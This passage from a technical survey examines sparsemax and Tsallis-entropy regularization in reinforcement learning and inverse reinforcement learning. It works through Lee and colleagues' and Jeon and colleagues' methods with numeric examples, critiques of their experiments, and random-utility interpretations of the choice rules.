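|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax, λ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Softmax, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.987 |
| Softmax, λ = 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| Softmax, λ = 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Softmax, λ = 0.072 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.000000001 |

No value of λ lets softmax divide its choices 60 to 40 between the good actions and also avoid the poor ones. Sparsemax does both, which is a better argument for it than the bounds are. The advantage is moderate, though, because at λ = 0.18 softmax still takes the second action about a quarter of the time and loses slightly less reward than sparsemax.

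An analyst of demonstrations also cannot set λ as freely as a designer can, because the choice implies something about the demonstrators. Using a λ that falls as the number of actions grows means assuming that demonstrators become more exact when they have more options.

Lee and colleagues were thinking of robots, whose number of actions grows when the designer divides a continuous control, such as a steering angle, into finer steps. The logarithmic bound is misleading in this case. If the value falls in equal steps from 1 to 0 across the control's range and λ = 1, softmax loses 0.40 on average with 11 settings and 0.42 with 1,001, although its bound rises from 2.4 to 6.9. Sparsemax's average loss falls from 0.10 to 0.014, because a finer grid places more near-best settings above any given one, which raises the threshold. The worst setting it still chooses is worth 0.7 on the coarse grid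 and 0.956 on the fine one. So under sparsemax, the same λ describes a more precise demonstrator whenever the analyst chooses a finer grid.

Lee and colleagues checked their bounds on a simulated unicycle that had to approach one point and avoid another. As they divided its controls more finely, the sparse policy's loss levelled off and the softmax policy's loss grew roughly logarithmically. Both losses stayed below their bounds. The softmax loss cannot grow forever, because the task's bounded rewards limit any loss. Lee and colleagues do not mention adjusting λ as the number of actions rose.

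They also measured the support with 25 actions while raising λ from 0.1 to 100. The share of actions the sparse policy used rose from 0.24, about six actions, to 0.99. The soft policy's reported share rose from 0.79 to 1.00. The 0.79 figure is puzzling because a softmax policy gives every action positive probability at any λ, as the paper points out earlier. Neither the paper nor its supplement explains the figure.

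The count more likely ignored probabilities below some small cutoff than lost them to rounding. If so, the 0.79 measures how many actions had probabilities above the cutoff, and the sparse policy's 0.24 may also leave out a few actions with small positive probabilities. Rounding is a less likely cause because, in the usual 64-bit arithmetic, exp(x) becomes exactly zero only when x is below about −745. At λ = 0.1, an action would have to be about 75 worse than the best, which is a lot for a task whose reward at each step is of the order of 1.

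### Why path consistency is weaker in the sparse case

Value iteration needs to know the transition probabilities. Nachum, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs*, adapted a method that learns from recorded paths instead. In a soft MDP, the optimal values and policy satisfy, for every action in every state,

V(s) = r(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) + γE[V(s′)].

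Conversely, any V and π that satisfy all these equations are optimal. Solving for the policy gives π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), and these probabilities sum to one only if V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), which is the soft Bellman equation. A learner can therefore use any segment of a recorded path, even one that a different policy produced, and adjust its estimates of V and π until the two sides of that segment's equation agree.

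For the sparse MDP, Nachum and colleagues use the equation

V(s) = r(s,a) + λ/2 − λπ(a|s) + β(a|s) − Λ(s) + γE[V(s′)].

β(a|s) is the multiplier from the one-state derivation. It is zero for actions in the support and makes up the shortfall for excluded actions. Λ(s) can be any number between −λ/2 and 0. The optimal V and π satisfy this equation, but so do other pairs. Nachum and colleagues prove only that any policy satisfying it comes within λ/(1 − γ) of the sparse optimum.

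The looseness comes from Λ, which the equation restricts only to a range. At the optimum, Λ(s) equals −(λ/2)Σπ(a|s)², which is −0.26 in the four-action example. This value varies with the policy, whereas the corresponding term for Shannon entropy is the same for every policy, so the soft equation can include it as a known constant. A wrong Λ doesn't affect a single choice, because it shifts V(s) without changing the probabilities. In a sequence, however, V(s) feeds into the action values of earlier states, so errors of up to λ/2 in either direction at each state can accumulate along the path.

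The weaker guarantee thus comes from this particular equation, not from having zero probabilities. Setting Λ(s) to −(λ/2)Σπ(a|s)² in every state reduces the conditions to the sparse Bellman equation, which has a unique solution.

With many actions, the losses from regularization and Λ total up to about 1.5λ/(1 − γ) in reward. Nachum and colleagues note that the soft method can have the better bound when the action set is small, since log|A| is below 1.5 with four actions or fewer.

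### Learning with sparse policies

Reinforcement learning experiments test sparsemax as an exploration method, so they are not evidence about how demonstrators choose. Because sparsemax can give an action zero probability, a learner that underestimates a good action may stop trying it and never correct the mistake. Standard convergence proofs for Q-learning, which estimates action values from experience, require the learner to keep trying every action in every state, and sparsemax alone does not ensure this.

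In the first tests, Lee and colleagues trained neural networks on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum on a cart and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm, with the controls divided at four levels of fineness. They combined three exploration methods (sparsemax, softmax and ε-greedy, which takes a random action with probability ε) with three forms of the Bellman update and three values of λ. On the pendulum, four of the five best combinations explored with sparsemax, but most of the five reached the maximum return, so the difference was mainly in speed. On the arm, sparsemax did slightly better than ε-greedy, and no softmax method was in the top five. Each result is an average of only three runs, so chance plays a large part in which five of the 28 methods came out best.

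Lee and colleagues' table of settings in the supplement lists a decay rate for ε under sparsemax exploration but none under softmax. This difference may be another confound. If the sparsemax runs also mixed in random actions, they had a safeguard against abandoning good actions that the softmax runs lacked.

The supplement also describes two tests, each with five runs, in which a point moves through a plane. In one, several goals were equally good. The sparsemax learner reached all of them without losing performance as their number grew, while softmax's return fell. In the other, a distant goal was worth 1,800 and nearer ones were worth 600, and sparsemax found the distant goal soonest. The second result is more surprising, because one might expect a rule that discards actions to settle on the nearer goals.

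The objection about equal λ applies less to Nachum and colleagues' experiments, because on their text-manipulation tasks they searched for the best λ for each task and method. An agent moved along a tape of characters and had to copy, reverse or otherwise transform the text, and a larger alphabet meant more actions. Over five runs, the soft method did better with small alphabets, but its advantage shrank as the alphabet grew, and eventually the sparse method did better. Nachum and colleagues suggest that when there are few actions, a larger share of them is worth exploring and exploration has less of a downside.

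They found the same advantage on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six controls. With three or five settings per control, there are 729 or 15,625 possible actions. The sparse method learned faster and earned more reward. The average probability of the soft policy's most likely action rarely exceeded 0.75, which means taking other actions at least 250 times in a 1,000-step run. For this task, they describe tuning only the learning rate, so a smaller λ might have narrowed the difference.

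The results in the 2019 paper on general q seem to favour less sparse rules. Lee and colleagues tried nine indices from 0.5 to 5 on simulated robots, with ten runs each. Indices of at least 1 but below 2 did better than the others. The best was 1.5 for HalfCheetah and a four-legged robot and 1.2 for a humanoid, while on a pushing task the index made little difference to the final return. Lee and colleagues explain the poor results at high q by the slope of the bonus. As an action's probability approaches zero, its bonus rises ever more steeply when q is below 2. The slope is constant at q = 2 and vanishes above 2, so the learner has little incentive to make a rare action more likely again.

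We can learn little about zero probabilities from these results, because none of the policies was sparse. Each policy drew its actions from a bell curve squashed into the allowed range, which gives every region of that range some probability for any q. The experiment also held λ fixed while varying q, which changed both the shape and the strength of the bonus, so their effects can't be separated. The paper then reports that its method beats a leading Shannon-entropy algorithm, using the best of the same nine q values for each task.

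Later evidence, including Li and colleagues' Atari comparison, does not settle which property matters. In their 2026 overview, Da Costa and Modenesi list more stable learning and the automatic removal of bad actions from large action sets among the reported benefits. Removing bad actions has better support in these experiments, mostly for problems with hundreds of actions or more. Shannon entropy did better in the tuned comparison for small action sets.

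## Inverse reinforcement learning with Tsallis entropy

A sparse MDP predicts the choices that follow from a known reward. In *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, Lee, Choi and Oh (2018) studied the inverse problem, in which only the choices are known. They followed Ziebart and colleagues' feature-matching argument but replaced Shannon entropy with Tsallis entropy.

### Feature matching with a different entropy

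Lee and colleagues look for the policy that maximizes the causal sparse Tsallis entropy, W(π), among all policies whose expected discounted feature counts equal the demonstrator's. The problem is awkward in this form because a policy affects the feature counts through both the actions it takes in each state and the states it reaches. For example, averaging a policy that always turns left with one that always turns right gives a policy that turns either way at each junction and reaches places that neither original policy reaches.

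The remedy is to optimize over visitation frequencies. Let ρ(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. Feature counts are then weighted sums, Σ ρ(s,a)φ(s,a), where φ(s,a) lists the features of the pair. The expected discounted visits to each state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the expected discounted number of transitions into it. Every ρ that satisfies this condition corresponds to exactly one policy, π(a|s) = ρ(s,a)/Σ_b ρ(s,b), so optimizing over ρ is equivalent to optimizing over policies.

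In these terms the entropy is

W = ½ Σ ρ(s,a)(1 − ρ(s,a)/Σ_b ρ(s,b)),

which is concave in ρ, and all the conditions are linear. Any policy that satisfies the first-order conditions is therefore a global maximum. Attach weights θ to the feature-matching conditions and a number V(s) to the bookkeeping condition of each state. For an action that the policy takes, setting the derivative with respect to ρ(s,a) to zero gives

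θ·φ(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a)V(s′) − V(s) = λ(π(a|s) − ½ − ½ Σ_b π(b|s)²).

The first two terms have the form of an action value, with θ·φ(s,a) as the reward. The other terms, except π(a|s), are the same for all actions in the state, so π(a|s) equals this action value divided by λ, minus a threshold. This is the sparsemax policy again, and V(s) satisfies the sparse Bellman equation. The weights that enforce the matching thus define a reward, and the matched policy is optimal in the sparse MDP with that reward.

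The choice of entropy can change both the policy and the feature weight. In a one-state example, four actions have a single feature, with values 1.0, 0.8, 0.3 and −1.0, and the demonstrator's average is 0.92. At λ = 1, maximizing Tsallis entropy gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.40, 0 and 0 and a feature weight of 1. Maximizing Shannon entropy gives probabilities of 0.68, 0.29, 0.03 and 0.0001 and a weight of about 4.35. Both policies reproduce the demonstrator's average exactly.

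The zero probabilities depended only on the average. A demonstrator who took the third action 3 times in a hundred could have the same average, and the Tsallis method would still assign that action zero probability. Under Shannon entropy, the matched policy also maximizes the likelihood of the recorded choices, but under Tsallis entropy it can give them a likelihood of zero.

### A worst-case guarantee in squared error

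Lee and colleagues justify the method with a theorem about prediction. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures the squared error of a probability forecast. If the forecast is p and the demonstrator takes action a, the score in their version is

½(1 − 2p(a) + Σ_b p(b)²).

It is 0 for a forecast that was certain and right, and 1 for one that was certain and wrong. Unlike log-loss, it stays finite when something happens that the forecast ruled out.

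The theorem concerns a game. A predictor commits to a policy π as its forecast in every state. An opponent, traditionally "nature", then picks the true policy to make the expected score as bad as possible, subject to producing the observed feature counts. The predictor's best strategy is the policy that maximizes W. (The printed theorem attaches the matching condition to the predictor's policy, but it has to restrict the opponent, who would otherwise be free to ignore the demonstrations.)

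The score is convex in the forecast and linear in the opponent's visitation frequencies, so a minimax theorem lets the two players move in the opposite order. A predictor who moves second and knows the true policy does best by forecasting that policy. The expected score in each state is then ½(1 − Σπ²), the Tsallis entropy, and adding it up along the path gives W. The opponent therefore chooses the policy with the highest W among those that fit the features.

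In the one-state example we can check the guarantee by hand. The sparsemax forecast satisfies p(a) ≥ f(a) − 0.4 for every action, where f(a) is the feature. Every demonstrator whose features average 0.92 therefore takes actions to which the forecast gave an average probability of at least 0.52. Since ½(1 + Σp²) is 0.76, the expected score is at most 0.24. The next table compares the two forecasts against all demonstrators with that average:

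| Forecast | Worst expected Brier score | Worst expected log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax (0.60, 0.40, 0, 0) | 0.240 | infinite |
| Softmax (0.68, 0.29, 0.03, 0.0001) | 0.250 | 0.73 |

Softmax forecasts are best under log-loss and sparsemax forecasts are best under squared error, but the penalties for choosing the wrong one are very unequal. Using softmax when squared error matters adds 0.01 to the loss, while using sparsemax when log-loss matters risks an infinite loss, for instance when a demonstrator takes the best action 96% of the time and the worst action the other 4%.

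Lee and colleagues describe the theorem as a straightforward extension to sequential decisions of results from Grünwald and Dawid's 2004 paper on game theory and maximum entropy. Ziebart and colleagues proved its Shannon counterpart, a log-loss guarantee, in 2010.

Like that guarantee, the theorem supports the inferential reading of a regularizer. It identifies the safest forecast for an analyst who knows only feature counts and is penalized by the square of each error. It makes no assumption about how the demonstrator chooses, so it can't be evidence that demonstrators avoid poor actions. The zeros in the forecast come from the scoring rule, under which a small probability on an unlikely action can add more penalty than it prevents. Lee and colleagues also present sparsemax as a model of experts whose set of acceptable actions varies from state to state, but the theorem is not evidence for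 or against that descriptive claim.

### The adversarial algorithm

Exact feature matching takes a lot of computation because every adjustment of the weights requires solving a new sparse MDP, which in turn requires the transition probabilities. Lee and colleagues avoid both requirements with a variant of Ho and Ermon's 2016 method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL).

The variant begins by relaxing the matching condition. If the analyst adds a convex penalty ψ on the reward weights, the problem becomes one of minimizing a distance between the learner's and the demonstrator's feature counts, minus λW(π). The shape of ψ determines the distance. One particular ψ, taken from Ho and Ermon, turns the problem into a contest between the learner and a discriminator, a network that outputs the probability D(s,a) that a given state–action pair came from the learner. Training repeats these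 steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its paths.
2. Train the discriminator to tell these paths from the demonstrations.
3. Improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with −log D(s,a) as the reward and λW(π) as a bonus.

Lee and colleagues call the result maximum causal Tsallis entropy imitation learning, or MCTEIL. It returns a policy but no usable reward, even though the theory behind it is about inferring rewards. For a fixed learner, the best discriminator D outputs the learner's share of the learner's and demonstrator's combined visits to each state-action pair. Once the learner copies the demonstrator, this share is one half everywhere, so −log D is the same for every action.

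MCTEIL also needs a policy for continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. Lee and colleagues use a mixture density network, which maps a state to a weighted mixture of Gaussians over actions. They compute the weights with sparsemax instead of the usual softmax, so the network can give some Gaussians zero weight. It can then use one Gaussian where the demonstrator always does the same thing and four where there are four good options.

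This sparsity is weaker than that of a sparse MDP, because a mixture with even one active Gaussian gives every action positive probability density. Only the component weights can reach zero, and the components are part of the network, unknown to the demonstrator.

The Tsallis entropy does have a practical advantage here. For a mixture of Gaussians, Shannon entropy has no exact formula, whereas the integral of π² in the Tsallis entropy at q = 2 does. If the weights are w_i, the means μ_i and the covariances Σ_i, the integral is

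Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j N(μ_i; μ_j, Σ_i + Σ_j),

where N(x; m, C) is the density at x of a Gaussian with mean m and covariance C. Each term measures how much two components overlap, so the bonus discourages components from piling up on the same action.

Lee and colleagues describe the entropy as proportional to the distance between the means, which overstates the effect. For two equally weighted components with one control and a standard deviation of 1, the entropy is 0.359 when the means coincide and 0.428 when they are 4 apart. Increasing the distance to 8 adds only about 0.001. The bonus therefore pushes overlapping components apart but has almost no effect once they are separated.

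### Tests on trained experts

In the first experiment, a point moves through a plane and should approach four attractors while avoiding four repulsors. From the centre, several directions are equally good. Lee and colleagues trained an expert with their own sparse-MDP method and drew 300 demonstrations from it. They compared MCTEIL with "soft GAIL", a version of GAIL that uses Shannon entropy and a mixture network with softmax weights. Both learners collected 500 episodes per iteration.

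The returns of MCTEIL and soft GAIL rose at a similar rate, which is unsurprising because a learner can earn a high return by always going to the same goal. But MCTEIL reached more of the goals with the same number of components, and by the end of training it had learned all the routes in the demonstrations. Soft GAIL's components tended to collapse onto each other.

The training method had already built the sparsemax rule into this demonstrator, so the result does not show that a sparse model suits demonstrators in general. A fairer test would also have included a demonstrator trained with Shannon entropy, to see whether the ranking reversed.

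It is also unclear whether the entropy caused the difference, because the learners also differed in the function that computes the weights and in how they calculated the bonus. MCTEIL used the exact formula for the integral, while soft GAIL had to estimate its entropy from sampled actions. In an appendix, Lee and colleagues report that MCTEIL performed poorly with a sampled estimate of the Tsallis entropy compared with the exact version. This suggests that a good part of the advantage came from the exact formula, which is a reason to use q = 2 in software but has nothing to do with how experts choose.

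The second experiment used four standard simulated-robot tasks: HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Reacher (an arm that must touch a target) and Ant. The experts were policies trained on the true reward with Trust Region Policy Optimization. Each learner received 4, 11, 18 or 25 demonstrations, and Lee and colleagues repeated every run with three random seeds. Besides soft GAIL, they tested behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to the recorded actions, and GAIL with a single Gaussian.

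As the number of demonstrations grew, MCTEIL earned the highest return on every task except Walker2d, where it and soft GAIL did about equally well. On Reacher, MCTEIL was best at every number of demonstrations, and behaviour cloning beat ordinary GAIL. MCTEIL and soft GAIL, the two mixture methods, consistently took the top two places, so much of their gain over the other methods seems to come from using mixtures. Lee and colleagues tuned the number of mixture components for both. The gap between MCTEIL and soft GAIL was measured with three seeds, and the same question about the exact formula applies to it.

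These experiments measure return under the true reward, which shows how well the learner performs the task but not how well sparsemax predicts an expert's choices. Lee and colleagues motivate random policies with the example of human drivers, who sometimes overtake and sometimes stay in lane in the same situation, but they didn't test their method on human demonstrations.

### A reward formula for any regularizer

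MCTEIL left open how to recover a reward under Tsallis entropy in practice. Jeon and colleagues answered this in 2020 for a broad class of regularizers, with a method that requires only the regularizer and its gradient. An earlier solution by Geist and colleagues required the transition probabilities and a formula for the action values that lead to a given policy, and that formula is available only for a few regularizers.

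Let π_E be the demonstrator's policy, and let Ω′(a) be the slope of the regularizer with respect to the probability of action a, evaluated at π_E. The reward is

t(s,a) = Ω′(a) − Σ_b π_E(b|s)Ω′(b) + Ω(π_E).

To see why it works, suppose that an agent who receives this reward uses the probabilities p in state s. Its expected reward minus the regularizer is

−[Ω(p) − Ω(π_E) − Σ_a Ω′(a)(p(a) − π_E(a|s))].

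The bracket is the Bregman divergence from π_E to p, which measures how far Ω at p lies above its tangent plane at π_E. Because Ω is strictly convex, this distance is positive unless p equals π_E. The agent can therefore receive at most zero in any state, and it receives zero only by copying the demonstrator. It also has no reason to plan, because every state is worth zero if it keeps copying.

Jeon and colleagues also show how their formula follows from the earlier solution. The slopes Ω′(a) are action values that lead to π_E. Subtracting the value of the state from them gives t, so the formula expresses an action's advantage. Because this subtraction changes the reward without changing the optimal policy, the formula is one of many rewards that fit.

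For Shannon entropy the formula reduces to λ log π_E(a|s). For Tsallis entropy at q = 2 and k = ½, the slope is λπ_E(a|s) plus a constant that cancels, and the reward is

λ(π_E(a|s) − ½ − ½ Σ_b π_E(b|s)²).

The same expression appears on the right-hand side of Lee and colleagues' first-order condition because, as Jeon and colleagues prove, t is always the derivative of the total regularization with respect to the visitation frequencies.

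The demonstrator in this example chooses the actions worth 1.0 and 0.8 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and never takes the actions worth 0.3 and −1.0. At λ = 1, the formula gives these four actions rewards of −0.16, −0.36, −0.76 and −0.76. The first two rewards correctly differ by 0.2. The excluded actions both get −0.76, the highest reward at which the demonstrator would still never take them, although one is much worse than the other. The Shannon formula would give both minus infinity.

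The regularizer also determines how heavily the learner is penalized for differing from the demonstrator. With Shannon entropy, the Bregman divergence is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/π_E), which is infinite if the learner takes any action that the demonstrator never takes. At q = 2 and k = ½, the divergence is (λ/2)Σ(p − π_E)², which uses the same squared error as the Brier score. If the learner followed softmax at λ = 1 in this example, it would take the two excluded actions about a quarter of the time, but its squared-error penalty would be only about 0.04.

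### Learning the reward from samples

The formula requires the demonstrator's probabilities, and an analyst has only samples. Jeon and colleagues therefore developed regularized adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (RAIRL). Its discriminator estimates the probability that a state–action pair came from the demonstrator, but they fix its form as

σ(r(s,a) − t(s,a;π)),

where σ is the logistic function, r is a reward network, and t(s,a;π) is the formula above applied to the learner's current policy π. Only r is trained in this step. The best r equals t(s,a;π) plus the logarithm of the ratio between the demonstrator's and the learner's visitation frequencies. When the learner matches the demonstrator, the logarithm is zero and r equals the reward in the formula. The contest thus ends with a reward that still ranks actions, which GAIL's does not. With Shannon entropy, RAIRL reduces to an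 existing method, adversarial IRL.

However, RAIRL still uses a logarithm even at q = 2. In each round, the policy step penalizes both the Bregman divergence from the previous policy and the KL divergence between the learner's and the demonstrator's visitation frequencies. If the demonstrator never takes an action, its log ratio is minus infinity as long as the learner still tries it, and once the learner stops, no data about that action remain.

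This difficulty showed up in the simplest test, a choice among four options with no later consequences. One artificial expert chose them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the other with 0, 0, 1/3 and 2/3. For the expert who used all four options, RAIRL recovered the rewards given by the formula. For the sparse expert, an ordinary reward network failed to recover the rewards of the two unused options, which Jeon and colleagues attribute to a lack of samples late in training. With their settings (λ = 5 and k = 1), the formula gives −7.8 for each unused option, −4.4 for the option chosen with probability 1/3, and −1.1 for the one chosen with probability 2/3.

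A second kind of reward network got all four right. Jeon and colleagues call it density-based because it estimates the expert's probabilities and converts them into rewards through the formula. The estimated probabilities must sum to one, so when two options account for all the observed choices, the network has to assign the other two probabilities near zero. They conclude that such a network is necessary when demonstrations are sparse. But the formula then determines the reward of an unused option, so getting that reward right only means agreeing with the formula. We can't tell from the expert's choices whether an unused option is slightly bad or terrible.

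The next test, Bermuda World, is a plane in which the agent starts at a random point on a line and moves in one of eight directions. The expert heads for one of three targets, with probabilities inversely proportional to the fourth power of their distances. From the middle of the starting line, it goes straight ahead 44 per cent of the time and along each forward diagonal 28 per cent, and it never takes the other five directions. This expert rules out actions, but its probabilities come from a rule about distance, so the test is less circular than the one whose expert was trained as a sparse MDP.

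Jeon and colleagues tested RAIRL on 1,000 demonstrations with Shannon entropy, Tsallis entropy at q = 2 and three other regularizers. During training, both kinds of reward network imitated the expert about equally well. In a more demanding test, which trained new agents from scratch on the learned rewards, the density-based network came closer to the expert, and λ above 1 gave better rewards than λ = 1. The best of these new agents matched the expert about as closely as behaviour cloning, which uses no reward. Jeon and colleagues scored each regularizer by its own divergence, so the results can't show which one described the expert best.

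The last tests used the simulated robots Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Ant. Experts and learners both had Gaussian policies, so no policy excluded any action. With 100 demonstrations and five runs per setting, RAIRL matched the expert's score on the first three tasks at q = 1, 1.5 and 2. On Ant it fell short after 2 million steps. The value of q did affect how closely the learner's probabilities matched the expert's. In most cases q = 2 gave the closest match on all three divergences Jeon and colleagues measured, and q = 1 gave the worst.

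Jeon and colleagues explain this by the shape of the divergence, which requires a tighter match as q rises. The strength of the regularizer could also explain it, as in other comparisons at equal λ. They list one λ per task, either 0.0001 or 0.000001. The bonus depends on the policy's density, which, unlike a probability, can be far above 1. At the narrowest width their networks allowed, a Gaussian over three controls has a peak density of about 63,000. At that peak, the Shannon bonus −log π is about −11 and the q = 2 bonus 1 − π is about −63,000, though actual policies were probably wider.

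The learned rewards themselves did not work on the robots. When Jeon and colleagues trained new agents on them, the agents' divergence from the expert did not fall properly. The researchers suspect that unbounded densities made training too noisy. Their evidence that RAIRL recovers a usable reward is therefore limited to problems with four or eight actions, where the experts followed rules the researchers wrote.

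### Little follow-up since 2025

There appears to be little work from 2025 and 2026 on inverse methods built on Tsallis entropy. Da Costa and Modenesi's 2026 overview of reinforcement learning with Tsallis entropy covers sparse MDPs and path consistency, but no inverse or imitation methods.

Recent research on IRL mostly keeps Shannon entropy. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) assumes that every agent follows the optimal policy with a Shannon bonus, and it fixes λ at 1 to match a standard econometric model of choice over time. *RIZE* (2025), an imitation method, starts from the same maximum-entropy objective and adds its own regularization of the reward.

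*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) examines how accurately a reward can be estimated from a limited record of choices. The analysis depends on Shannon entropy. It starts from λ log π(a|s), the Shannon case of Jeon and colleagues' formula, which is finite only if the demonstrator takes every action with positive probability. The proofs use this condition directly, and the error bounds contain log(1/α), where α is the smallest probability the estimated policy may assign. This factor grows without limit as α goes to zero. A statistical theory for demonstrators who never take some actions would need a different starting point, and the q = 2 formula is a natural candidate because it stays finite at zero.

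## What kind of chooser each regularizer describes

All of these inverse methods require the analyst to pick a regularizer first. One way to pick it is to ask why the demonstrator sometimes takes a worse action. The demonstrator may misjudge values, randomize on purpose, find exact control or careful attention too demanding, or never consider some actions. Each explanation can lead to choice rules like those above, but λ, q, and the entropy that the Bellman equations add to a state's value mean something different in each.

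### Noisy judgements of value

The standard account in economics is the random-utility model, in which the chooser takes the action with the largest Q(a) + ε(a). The noise ε(a) may be an error of judgement or a passing taste that the analyst cannot see. If the noise terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale λ, the choice probabilities are exactly softmax, and each noise term has a standard deviation of about 1.28λ. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021) uses softmax to model people who choose under time pressure.

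With two actions, only the difference between the noise terms matters. Lee, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader with Unbounded Perturbations in Bandit Problems*, explain how to read its distribution off the regularizer. If x is the probability of the first action, the slope of the regularizer at x is the number that ε(2) − ε(1) stays below with probability x. For Tsallis entropy this slope is

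λkq(x^(q−1) − (1 − x)^(q−1))/(q − 1).

At q = 2 and k = ½ the slope equals λ(2x − 1), so the noise difference is uniform between −λ and λ. For every q above 1 the difference is bounded, and the bound is the gap at which the agent drops the worse action. For q below 1, the probability of a large difference falls only as a power of its size, and at q = ½ the variance is infinite. In this account λ is the typical size of a misjudgement, and q determines how large the rarest misjudgements can be. However, choices between two actions can't distinguish every value of q. At q = 3 the slope is also a multiple of 2x − 1, so sparsemax (q = 2) with a different λ fits those choices just as well.

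The uniform difference cannot come from two independent errors with the same distribution. The characteristic function (a Fourier transform) of such a difference is never negative, but the uniform distribution's, sin(λt)/(λt), is negative for some t. Unlike a softmax chooser, a two-action sparsemax chooser therefore does not misjudge each action independently with errors from the same distribution. It is more natural to read the chooser as comparing the two actions directly and misjudging the gap between them. For q = ½, Lee, Ito and colleagues find numerically that two independent errors with the same distribution can probably produce the required difference.

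With more actions, the link between noise and regularizers holds in only one direction. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved in 2002 that every random-utility model with continuously distributed noise has a regularizer that gives the same probabilities. But *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* (2015) reports a regularizer, −Σ log p(a), that matches no random-utility model once there are four or more actions. Kim and Tewari prove the same for Tsallis entropy in *On the Optimality of Perturbations in Stochastic and Adversarial Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2019). Their theorem does not settle whether sparsemax matches a random-utility model, because they define the entropy only for indices between 0 and 1, and their test for random utility uses strict inequalities that no rule that gives some actions zero probability can satisfy.

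With three actions, sparsemax is a random-utility model, though an odd one. The chooser picks two of the three actions at random, draws u uniformly between 0 and 1, subtracts λu from the value of one and λ(1 − u) from the value of the other, and takes whichever of the three actions now has the highest value. For example, with values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 and λ = 1, the chooser takes the first action 60 per cent of the time after marking down the first and second, 20 per cent of the time after marking down the first and third, and always after marking down the second and third. Overall, the chooser takes the first action 60 per cent of the time, the second 40 per cent of the time and the third never, exactly as under sparsemax. The two agree for any three values.

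With four actions no noise works. Let A, B and C be worth 0.2 each and D nothing, again at λ = 1:

| Values of A, B, C, D | Sparsemax probability of A |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 0.300 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.067 |

Improving B alone lowers A's probability by 10 percentage points, and so does improving C alone. Under random utility, A stops being chosen only when the improved B or the improved C beats it, so improving both can lower its probability by at most 20 points. Under sparsemax, improving both lowers it by 23.3 points, because the improved B pushes D out of the support and leaves fewer actions to lose probability when C improves. The example still holds if we add actions whose values are too low to enter the support. Sparsemax with four or more actions is therefore not a random-utility model, no matter how the noise terms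 are correlated.

In a sequence of decisions, it also matters whether the noise is taste or error. The softmax value of the four-action state at λ = 1 was about 1.90, of which only 0.68 was expected reward. If ε(a) is a real passing taste with mean zero, the chooser can expect to enjoy 1.90, because the action taken is usually one that appeals at that moment. If ε(a) is a mistake, the chooser can expect only 0.68, and planning as if the state were worth 1.90 overrates it. The soft Bellman equation therefore suits tastes better than errors, and economists use it to model tastes in dynamic discrete choice. *Perturbed utility Markovian traffic equilibrium* (2026) extends such models to travellers choosing a route step by step. It replaces the noise with a general convex cost, so some roads can have probability zero.

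### Deliberate randomization and costly control

Read literally, the regularized objective describes someone who chooses probabilities and likes to spread them across actions. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (Fosgerau and Rehbeck, 2023) traces this preference for randomizing to a 1985 suggestion by Mark Machina and cites several experiments that support it. Under this account, λ is the strength of the preference. The index q determines the marginal value of giving probability to an action that had none, which is finite only when q is above 1.

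A demonstrator may instead dislike complicated gambles. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (Dong and Mononen, 2026) studies people who rank lotteries by expected utility minus a term c(P) that depends only on the probabilities and is zero for a sure thing. A positive c is a cost of complexity, and a negative c is enjoyment of the gamble itself. An entropy bonus makes c negative. If c is concave, as in the paper's account of complexity costs, then expected utility minus c is convex in the probabilities, so the person never gains by mixing two actions and would look like an ordinary optimizer. An entropy-regularized model is therefore a poor fit for people who dislike complicated gambles, even though their preferences have the same algebraic form.

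In a related account, errors come from imperfect control. The chooser knows which action is best but needs effort to avoid slipping into another one, and λ sets how heavily that effort counts against value. Suppose the worse of two actions is worth 2 less and the chooser currently slips into it 1 per cent of the time. Eliminating the slip would raise expected value by 0.02. At λ = 1, the extra effort counts as 0.056 under the Shannon regularizer and 0.0099 under sparsemax, so only the sparsemax chooser eliminates the slip. In this account, a high q means that removing the last errors takes little effort.

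A taste for variety and an aversion to the effort of control give the same choice probabilities in a single state, but they can give different ones over a sequence of states. The first adds a bonus for randomness, which is zero when the choice is certain, while the second subtracts a penalty for control, which is zero when the choice is uniformly random. Under Shannon entropy, the resulting values differ by λ log n in a state with n actions. A later fork into two equally good roads therefore adds λ log 2 to a road's value for someone who enjoys variety, but adds nothing for someone who finds control effortful, because choosing at random between equally good roads needs no control. If a demonstrator prefers junctions with many exits, an analyst would infer a higher reward for those junctions under the control account than under the variety account.

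Both accounts fail when some actions are similar. The regularizers in this family depend only on the action probabilities, so they imply that a driver who intends to steer at 10 degrees needs as much effort to avoid steering at 11 as to avoid steering at 90, but real slips are mostly close to the intended action. Likewise, alternating between two brands of the same soup has the same entropy as alternating between soup and fish, though it offers little variety to someone who likes varied meals.

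### Costly attention

A chooser may also err because finding out the values takes effort. Matějka and McKay worked out this case in 2015, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues build on their result. The chooser starts with beliefs about which situation has arisen and can learn more before acting. Learning costs λ per unit of information, where Shannon entropy measures the information. The best plan is then

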